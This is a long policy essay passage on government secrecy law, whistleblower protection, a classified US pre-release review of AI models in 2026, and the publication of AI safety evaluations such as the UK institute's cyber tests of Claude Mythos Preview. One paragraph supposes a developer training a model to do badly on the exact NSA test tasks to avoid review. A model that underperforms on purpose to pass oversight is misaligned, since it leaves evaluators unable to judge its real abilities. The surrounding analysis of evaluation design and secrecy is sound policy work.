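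A judge's private inspection of documents does not guarantee their release. In one case, a trial judge ordered the government to disclose information in two legal memoranda, or to replace some of it with a neutral phrase the judge had written. The Department of Justice reports that the appeals court in New York read the full memoranda and the government's classified explanation, and agreed with the government that the passages concerned an intelligence activity.

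Judges have good reasons to be cautious about ordering the release of secrets. Like the junior officials who classify documents, they rarely know what other information an adversary could combine with a fact, and they cannot undo a release. Federal judges also cannot be removed by voters, who can hold a president responsible for a failure of defence.

The objection to deference is that the court mostly tests how well an agency has written its statement. Officials who write many of these statements learn to make them specific and plausible. The requester cannot contradict a statement without seeing the record, so the judge hears a full argument from only one side. In other technical disputes, such as patent cases, judges manage by hearing experts from both sides.

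Judges can get more help reviewing secret documents without making them public. In the 1980s, a judge in Washington appointed a lawyer with a security clearance to examine a sample of thousands of pages about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran. Judges can also check for themselves whether a report mentions a radar, as the judge in *Reynolds* could have done, and still defer to the agency on what a rival air force would learn from the radar's frequency.

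A lawsuit sometimes succeeds where a request alone would probably fail, because government lawyers have to defend each deletion. *Secrecy's End*, by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, describes how the Pentagon in 2017 classified overseas troop numbers that it had routinely published. A FOIA suit eventually led to their release. They showed that, despite its promises, the Trump administration had not cut troop levels in Iraq until the very end of the President's first term and had not fully withdrawn from Syria.

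### The state secrets privilege

A FOIA requester who loses does not get the records, but an injured person who needs secret evidence to prove a claim may lose compensation as well. In *United States v. Reynolds*, the 1953 case about the B-29 crash, the Supreme Court set out when the government can withhold such evidence under the state secrets privilege.

The head of the department responsible must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge then asks whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege holds no matter how great the need. The judge should not insist on reading the evidence if the government can show the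 danger in some other way, which is how the Air Force kept the accident report from the trial judge.

When the government successfully invokes the state secrets privilege in a civil suit, the secret evidence is excluded and, in principle, the case continues without it. But a court may dismiss the case if the plaintiff cannot prove it, or the government cannot defend itself, without that evidence. In a criminal trial, if prosecutors will not disclose secret evidence that the defence needs, the judge can allow a summary instead or, failing that, dismiss charges. Secrecy therefore places much of the burden on the government when it prosecutes someone, but on the plaintiff when the government is sued.

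The Supreme Court applied the state secrets privilege in March 2022 in *United States v. Zubaydah*. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted testimony from two contractors who had helped design the CIA's interrogation programme, for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA site. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the site was in Poland. The majority held that the government could still block the testimony, because it would in effect officially confirm the site's location, and foreign intelligence services might stop cooperating if the CIA did not keep its promises of secrecy.

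Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought the Court was protecting a fact everyone knew, and he suspected the government of trying to avoid embarrassment. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the location could stay secret but would have let the contractors testify about the treatment without saying where it happened. Her approach resembles FOIA's requirement to release the parts of a record that can be separated from the exempt parts, and it would have addressed most of the government's stated concern.

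The next day, in *FBI v. Fazaga*, the Court considered a claim by three Muslim men in California that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A 1978 surveillance law lets judges examine some surveillance records privately to decide whether the surveillance was legal. The men argued that this procedure replaced the privilege in cases like theirs. The Court unanimously disagreed, but it did not decide whether the lower courts should dismiss the claims.

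### The Pentagon Papers

Sometimes a journalist already has the secret information and the government wants to prevent its publication. American courts call an order that does this a prior restraint, and they presume that it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

In June 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam that Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, had copied. The government asked the courts to stop the newspaper, but on 30 June the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban on publication. Every justice also wrote separately. Lawyers usually quote the test from Justice Stewart's opinion, in which he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct,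 immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. A deferential court would have blocked publication because of predictions that the government's own lawyer later disowned. But the papers were a history that ended in 1968, so the Supreme Court's decision is a weaker guide to how courts would treat a current weapon design. The decision also left the government free to prosecute people after publication. Prosecutors charged Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of the government's misconduct.

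### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979, the government won an injunction barring a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine had sent a draft to the Department of Energy, whose officials said it contained Restricted Data, although Morland had never had access to secret documents. Unlike the laws at issue in the Pentagon Papers case, the Atomic Energy Act allows the government to seek an injunction.

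The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances, but Morland and his editors refused them because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could publish. The lawyers therefore could not tell their clients what they had heard in the closed hearings. Each side filed sworn statements from physicists. One said that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from an encyclopaedia entry, while Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the first bombs, supported the government. Judge Robert Warren did not let the lawyers question these experts, and turned down a suggestion that he appoint a panel to advise him.

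In March Warren barred publication, finding that it could cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government had claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner. Warren reasoned that a mistake in the magazine's favour might lead to nuclear war, after which nobody would have a right to publish anything. This is a reasonable way to weigh a small chance of a huge disaster, but it gives the word "immediate" hardly any meaning.

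The secret came out anyway. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed weapon designs on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, where the government said it had ended up by mistake. Defending the injunction also confirmed that Morland was broadly right, which a foreign reader could not otherwise have been sure of. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a programmer who had worked out a design as a hobby. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article that November.

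The appeals court therefore never ruled on whether the Constitution lets the government suppress nuclear information that a private citizen has worked out. Warren's temporary order came from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. In 1980 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute anyone involved, which removed another chance to settle the question.

### Could the government classify AI research?

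In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether the United States could classify dangerous AI research as it does nuclear research. They conclude that no existing law gives an agency this power, and that Congress would have to grant it clearly, perhaps using the Atomic Energy Act as a model. If a researcher meant to publish despite the classification, the government would have to ask a court to stop them, and the court's order would be a prior restraint.

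The government would then have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher attribute this test to the whole Supreme Court, although it comes from Stewart's opinion, which only one other justice joined. They think the government could meet it only with hard evidence. In 1979 the government could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs had caused in tests, but in September 2025, they wrote, nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing system for releasing AI models, provided it has clear criteria, quick decisions and a right to go to court.

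This seems right for a general discovery about how to train models, whose dangers depend on what many other people do later. The government would have a stronger case against a paper that gave a working method for breaking into a particular water system. It could also much more easily restrict research it pays for under a classified contract, because the researchers would have agreed to secrecy beforehand.

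Mark and Scher also note that leaks are difficult to prosecute because a trial may reveal more secrets than the leak did. They worry that classified AI research would be harder to contain than nuclear research, since developing AI may require much less than building a bomb, which takes scarce materials.

### Reporting wrongdoing from inside the government

Outsiders can request or sue for only what they suspect exists. Employees often know more, but it is a crime for them to give classified information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it. The law instead provides official channels for reporting concerns.

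Most federal employees may take classified evidence of wrongdoing to their agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. The intelligence agencies have a separate system under a 1998 law. An employee with an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law or a false statement to Congress, reports it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency head should send it to the intelligence committees within seven days.

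In 2019 an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting intelligence director did not forward it to Congress, because Justice Department lawyers had advised him that it did not meet the law's definition of an urgent concern. Congress learned of the complaint only because Atkinson told the intelligence committees it existed, and received it after a public dispute. Congress has since given the inspector general the authority to decide which complaints are urgent, but a president can still dismiss an inspector general, as Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

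Protection against retaliation is also weak. The 1998 law did not forbid retaliation. President Obama banned it by directive in 2012, and Congress wrote similar protections into law in 2014 and extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018. An intelligence employee who loses a job or clearance can appeal to a panel of inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy, and courts rarely review clearance decisions.

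The official channels also work poorly when the problem is the government's interpretation of the law. Edward Snowden could have reported the bulk collection of telephone records to an inspector general. But the surveillance court had approved the programme and the committees knew about it, so the inspector general might well have answered that it was legal.

Nuclear workers at private companies have somewhat better protection. Federal law forbids plants such as the one in Erwin from punishing employees who report safety concerns to their employer or the NRC. Workers who are punished can complain to the Labor Department and go to court if it has not decided within a year.

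### Protection for staff at AI companies

General employment law mainly protects people who report that their employer has broken a law. Staff at an AI company may therefore be unprotected if they report something dangerous that no law forbids. They may also have signed confidentiality agreements. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise the company, after reports that they risked losing shares if they refused to sign.

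California addressed part of this gap in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

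The California law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A contractor or an engineer on another team who noticed a falsified test result would have to rely on more general protections. California also cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets. If a company's model failed a classified test, an employee could not lawfully give the details to the state attorney general.

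A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of dangers to public safety or national security even if the company had broken no law. Whistleblowers could take complaints to the Labor Department and then to court, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to remove these rights. The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

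### Leaks as a last resort

Someone who has tried the lawful channels, or does not trust them, may go to a journalist. In the United States, a leaker cannot defend against an Espionage Act charge by showing that the disclosure served the public. Hathaway found that no court in such a case had examined whether a classification marking was justified, even though the act refers to information about national defence and does not mention classification.

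Rahul Sagar thinks that some leaks are justified because judges and legislators depend on the executive for evidence. In *Secrets and Leaks* he argues that a leaker should have clear evidence of wrongdoing, reveal no more than necessary and avoid disproportionate harm to security. He also wants leakers to identify themselves so that the public can judge their motives. That is a lot to ask of someone who may go to prison, but an anonymous official can easily leak selectively to damage a rival.

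David Pozen argues in "The Leaky Leviathan" (2013) that the government tolerates so many leaks partly because senior officials benefit from them. They often give secrets to reporters to build support for a policy, and these planted stories are more believable if reporters also receive leaks that the White House did not want. This helps explain why prosecutions have been rare. It also suggests that leaks are an uneven check, since a senior official who leaks to promote a policy runs less risk than a junior one who leaks to expose a mistake.

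Leaks can do serious harm. In early 2023, secret assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated in online chat groups, along with evidence of American spying on allies such as South Korea and Israel. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, later pleaded guilty to sharing them. He exposed no wrongdoing and seems mainly to have wanted to impress his friends.

Even conscientious leakers can misjudge the danger of releasing a secret, and a single misjudgment is enough to expose it. Hathaway reports that more than 4.2 million people held clearances in 2019. If one in 100,000 of them leaked a secret each year in the mistaken belief that the public had to see it, there would be about 42 harmful leaks annually.

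The cases of Ellsberg and Snowden show that whether a leak is justified depends heavily on what the leaker selects. Ellsberg withheld the volumes on peace negotiations from the newspapers. Snowden's first disclosure, the court order for telephone records, came close to meeting Sagar's conditions because it revealed how the government was interpreting a law and named no target of surveillance. But he also gave journalists many files on spying abroad, which is much harder to justify as a way of informing Americans about the collection of their own records.

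A leaker who reveals that a programme exists, or how officials interpret a law, can start a public debate without giving an adversary much technical help. The technical details of a pathogen or weapon design are more dangerous to leak, and the leaker usually cannot tell which ones a foreign laboratory is missing. An inspector general or committee could investigate an employee's complaint without publishing those details, but the employee has little reason to go to either if the agency can block the report or revoke their clearance for making it.

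## The classified United States rules for testing AI models

Since the summer of 2026 the US government has reviewed some advanced AI models before their developers release them. The tests are classified. The government has also withheld the rules for the reviews, even though a White House official implied in August that those rules were unclassified.

### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of them (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

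A May draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with the most capable models before anyone else received them. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. CBS News reported that President Trump called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

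The order's third section, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and deciding how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.

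The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", whom the two choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The public may wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners get access first.

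The order classified the measuring process but not the framework, as Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) points out. It also did not require officials to publish the framework.

The order also says that the section cannot be read as permission for mandatory licensing of AI models. That limit applies only to the section, so the government can still restrict a model under other laws. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the framework in its title as voluntary "with mandatory implications". The government used one of its other powers ten days after the order was signed.

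### Ninety minutes to comply

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sent Anthropic a directive about two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access to both models worldwide. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government had never used this export authority to control access to an AI model.

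Export controls cover both sales abroad and the release of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. A company that cannot sort its users by nationality in ninety minutes may have to cut off everyone, which could explain why Americans lost access too.

The bureau first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Officials did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them. In late June, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted, although there was no public order requiring this.

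The public therefore knows what kind of legal power the government used against Anthropic but very little about why. Officials could have had a good reason for silence at first, since describing an easy way to misuse a model while it was online would have helped attackers. That reason weakened once Anthropic suspended access, and after 30 June officials could at least have described the type of danger and what had changed.

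The restrictions came without an explanation, so people have looked for other motives. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, citing the news agency UPI, reported that the restrictions followed a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. The timing does not show that the dispute caused them. The same directive could have come from an official with sound evidence of danger or from one with a grudge, and outsiders cannot tell which.

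Anthropic's customers also had few ways to challenge the decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the law that companies normally use to have a court review an agency's actions, though they can still bring constitutional claims. A company called Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

### The testing centre stops publishing

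The government already had a civilian body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it early in Trump's second term. It tested models before release and published assessments of what they could do.

In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing those assessments while the government carried out the new order. They also had it take down a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued testing models internally. The Wall Street Journal reported this in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which appeared in Hindustan Times.

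The newspaper's unnamed sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight. Other officials were upset that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's role. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials can have real security concerns and also want more influence.

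In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as no longer publishing its research, although the order's 60 days had ended on 1 August. A pause might have been sensible during those 60 days, while agencies decided which findings were too sensitive to publish.

CAISI also lacked steady leadership. In April the White House asked Collin Burns to resign days after he became director. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, the Washington Post reported (cited in MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, although an official said the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman then became acting director while also running the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. As of August, the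 Commerce Department had not said when it would appoint a permanent director.

Some members of Congress objected to the silence. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released, he supported a role for the NSA but argued that published findings help other researchers. He also said that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants a law making CAISI permanent.

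It is less clear what Congress has received. Protect Democracy alleged on 1 September that Congress had not seen the new regime's rules, though if a few members had received a classified briefing, the public might not know.

### A framework for invited companies

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official would not describe its contents and said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". The next day White House staff went through it with selected companies. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), while uninvited companies learned nothing.

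Some of the contents reached the press anyway. People briefed on the meetings said that the framework covered closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it apparently did not define those terms clearly. The developer of a closed-source model keeps its inner workings private. The framework did not cover open models, which anyone can download.

During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. If these accounts are accurate, the framework would place a considerable burden on developers, because their engineers would have to limit their work on a nearly finished product for a month.

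Companies can still disclose their own participation. In September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". The disclosure is useful, but OpenAI has an interest in appearing safe and cooperative.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for records. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the full text of the framework and records of who was taking part and under what legal authority. It also sought similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House had announced in July under the same executive order. GOLD EAGLE brings companies and agencies together to find and repair software flaws.

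The Office of the National Cyber Director answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. By the end of the month, no agency had produced a record. The group sued on 1 September and asked for an order requiring the agencies to hand over the records by 30 September.

It gave several reasons for the hurry. Companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE depend on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were due to expire on 30 September. The Senate had passed a stopgap bill that would extend them only to 11 December. Protect Democracy argued that Congress should know how the clearinghouse worked before deciding whether to renew them. New models were also going through the reviews every few weeks, so each month of delay meant more decisions under rules that outsiders could not examine.

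In a joint report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the text of the framework, GOLD EAGLE's terms for AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It did not ask for classified tests or the threshold. The Information reported that the two sides had reached an agreement that month.

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, not even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a news site's account of the letter and its index, gives these details:

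| Withheld records | Dates | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

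The messages show that officials were already clearing partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the finished framework. They must have made the earliest choices using other criteria, or no written criteria.

### Do the exemptions fit?

To withhold the framework under Exemption 1, the government must show that officials properly classified it. The August remark makes this harder but not impossible, because President Obama's order on classification lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, as long as a senior official takes part in or directs the decision and considers each document individually. A judge could therefore ask when officials classified the framework, who approved the classification, and whether everyone who had already seen the framework at the company meetings held a clearance.

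According to Bot Mutiny, the government claimed in the letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that matches none of the three levels in the classification order. This may be careless drafting, but it matters because the government is asking a court to defer to its judgement about that damage.

The government's Exemption 3 claim relies on the same 2015 act that Congress had to decide whether to renew. The act keeps secret the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as samples of malicious code. Some of the partner messages might contain such information, but the act seems unlikely to cover all seven pages of a framework that the government wrote itself.

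Exemption 5 covers internal advice, conversations with lawyers and certain communications with the President. Advice loses much of its protection when an agency adopts it as policy, and the framework appears to be final. The protection for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely as policy, because she did not want the executive to govern by secret law. The White House has shown the AI framework to companies as well as officials, so Protect Democracy's case may be stronger in that respect. However, other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and the foreign aid directive was not classified.

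The government's claim to secrecy is strongest for the partner messages, under Exemption 4. It explained that the names came from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence. A 2019 Supreme Court decision made the exemption easier to use for such lists, because an agency no longer has to show that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm.

### What secrecy could protect

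Officials have said little in public about why the whole regime should be secret. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House argued that some parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that security tests could contain classified information.

The tests may be valuable to an enemy. To find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, testers need realistic targets, and a description of those targets could show where real networks are weak. Keeping the tests secret also gives American agencies time to use what they learn before anyone else does.

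Developers might manipulate tests that they can see. A company that wants to avoid a month's delay could train a model to do badly on the exact tasks the NSA uses while leaving its real abilities intact. The order allows the NSA to share its assessments with developers, so secrecy prevents this manipulation only if the NSA also keeps the exact tasks from them.

A list of trusted partners could help a thief, because each partner has early access to a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release widely, and some partners probably guard it less well than the developer does. The list could also show which utilities have not yet had a chance to look for flaws in their own systems.

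The method is also new, and officials may need to change it several times a year. If they published an early version, companies might invest in meeting a standard that is soon replaced, and critics might treat every revision as a favour to someone. These risks are mostly a reason to put a date and version number on the framework rather than to keep it secret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology routinely publishes drafts for comment and then revises them.

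### What secrecy makes impossible

Suppose a small company that protects hospital networks asks to become a trusted partner and the government turns it down. A larger competitor gets access and uses the new model to win the small company's customers. Because the criteria are secret, the small company cannot tell whether it failed a reasonable test or whether someone favoured its competitor, and an official who treated both companies fairly cannot prove it. If the criteria were public and required, for example, a secure building, the company could show that it had one or move to one.

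Favouritism is a concern in this case. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of pitting companies against one another for favourable treatment and of retaliating against AI companies that refused to allow some uses of their technology. Allen works for the plaintiff and writes as an advocate. But the removal of a CAISI director over his former employer suggests that a company's standing with the White House can affect decisions about testing.

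FOIA requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies, and bars them from using an unpublished one against anyone who had no actual notice of it. The government could argue that a voluntary framework is not such a rule, or that an exemption applies. The companies at the August meetings have had notice, unlike their competitors.

Secrecy also makes work harder for people who are trying to reduce the same risks. Protect Democracy submitted a declaration from Josh Becker, a California state senator, and told the court that a state legislature was voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Independent testers cannot tell whether the government already checks for a danger they have found. *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, a statement by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares AI to banking, where outside auditors need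 to know what counts as a violation. The comparison is fair for the rules but not for the tests, because someone could use the tests, unlike a bank's accounts, to learn how to attack a power station.

### Which parts should stay secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the content of the tests. Someone who obtained the tasks, the simulated networks and the scoring could attack similar networks or train a model to cheat, and very few members of the public could use the material to protect themselves. Somebody outside the NSA should still check that the tests work, because a bad test could let a dangerous model through or delay a harmless one. CAISI's scientists could do this if they had clearances and a right to see the files, and so could the Government Accountability Office.

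It is less clear whether the government should publish the threshold. Companies could measure their own products against the published key lengths for encryption, but a cyber score means little to anyone who has not seen the test. Publishing the number could help an adversary learn what American agencies fear, while giving a small developer almost no information about its duties. The government could instead publish a description in words, such as "able to break into a well-defended network without human help", and tell each developer its own exact result. Developers would also need a way to ask for a second test. The framework already lets them ask whether a model is covered, so the exact threshold can reasonably stay secret for now.

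The government should publish nearly all of the review procedure. A hostile state gains very little from learning how long a review lasts, which offices take part or how a developer can object to the result. Officials could remove the few details that would help someone break into the place where the model is kept. They have given the framework to several companies, which foreign intelligence services already have strong reasons to spy on, so hiding it from everyone else probably adds little protection.

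The names of developers and trusted partners should be treated differently. The few companies that build such models are already well known, and OpenAI has announced its own participation, so publishing which developers have joined would give an attacker no obvious help. Partners' names deserve more protection while the partners have a model that others do not. The government could still publish the selection criteria, the number of partners in each industry and whether any foreign governments are among them. A congressional committee should see the full list and the applicants that officials refused, because a list of successful applicants alone would not reveal favouritism. Once the model is on general sale, the security reason for hiding most of the names disappears, though the commercial reason may remain.

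There is no good security reason to hide the legal basis for the rules, since knowing which statute the government relies on would not help an attacker. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The government may have a simple answer, since it hardly needs a special statute to examine a product at a company's invitation. But it needs more authority to decide which customers may buy the product first, or to have it withdrawn in ninety minutes.

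The only record the government identified on the subject is the May draft order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Courts often let agencies keep such legal advice confidential, but the government can publish its conclusion without the advice, and it could name the law it relies on in one sentence.

### An intelligence director and a new Congress

Gizmodo reported that in early October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Force has demanded reports of AI incidents. If it takes over records about the testing framework, the public may find them even harder to get, because the director has a legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, and courts accept that duty as a ground for withholding records under FOIA. That argument would be more familiar than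 the government's present one about the 2015 cybersecurity act.

Some legislators might learn more under the same arrangement. The law requires the director to keep the congressional intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, and those committees have staff with security clearances. CAISI has no equivalent duty. But officials could deny that testing a company's product is an intelligence activity. Congress would then have to settle the question by changing the law or using its power over budgets.

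The Congress elected in November will meet in January 2027, and members of the incoming majorities have promised to investigate AI companies' ties to the White House. Their committees could demand the seven-page framework and the partner messages without waiting for the lawsuit, because FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress. The White House could still claim executive privilege, most plausibly for the draft order and its legal discussion, but the claim would be weaker for a framework it has already shared with companies. Congress could also avoid a long fight over old documents by requiring the government to publish the criteria and legal authority for any future review, while leaving the tests classified.

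## Publishing the results of AI safety evaluations

While the United States keeps the rules of its AI testing secret, Britain's government testers publish many of their results, and several AI companies issue long reports with each major model. These reports describe safety evaluations, which test what a system can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards work. A tester can publish part of an evaluation and withhold the rest. For example, a company can disclose that it tested whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and report the results, without publishing the questions.

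The table divides an evaluation into seven layers and lists what four kinds of reader could gain from each.

| Layer | Regulator | Rival developer | Independent researcher | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Can ask for the results | Almost nothing | Can ask why no results appeared | Almost nothing |
| What it measured | Can spot dangers nobody tested for | Which risks others take seriously | Can spot the same gaps | A hint of what experts fear |
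| Method | Can judge whether the test was sound | A design to copy | Can criticise or imitate it | Tips on getting more out of a model |
| Overall score | A basis for action | A target to beat | Can follow trends | Which model to seek out |
| Conditions and uncertainty | How far to trust the score | How much computing the result took | Can check whether a difference is chance | What an attack might cost |
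| Test items | Can check the scoring | Can train a model on them | Can repeat the test | Practice material, sometimes instructions |
| Harmful outputs and unpatched flaws | Can demand repairs | Little, unless its own software is affected | Can check that the danger is real | Something close to a weapon |

An evaluation score helps an attacker a little, but a list of unpatched flaws helps a great deal. Regulators benefit from having the scores, the flaws, the test method and the test items, and a developer can share all of these with them confidentially. Rival developers mostly want the method and the test items, so a company may have a commercial reason to withhold information that poses no danger to the public.

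### The UK institute's reports on Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's technology department, tested Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had found thousands of software flaws. AISI published the results in April 2026, within a week of the model's announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6,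 averaged 16.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. AISI warned that this failure was not very reassuring, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the equipment.

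A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. It took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Because AISI published the number of attempts, readers can calculate how likely it is that the rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" would occur by chance. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, is better evidence of improvement.

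The May report also explained the weaknesses of AISI's estimate of the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

Neither report includes the tasks, the instructions given to the model or a record of a successful attack. These omissions are easy to defend, since most readers do not need them to understand the result. The reports also do not state whether Anthropic could ask for changes before publication, which AISI could have disclosed without helping an attacker.

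Readers drew conclusions that went beyond AISI's own. AISI had shown that models got further when allowed to process more tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies use as a unit for billing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relayed Drew Breunig's inference that defenders would have to use more tokens to find flaws than attackers would use to exploit them. This could help both security managers and criminals plan their budgets, although criminals can discover that more tokens help by running a model for longer.

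### What Anthropic published and what it removed

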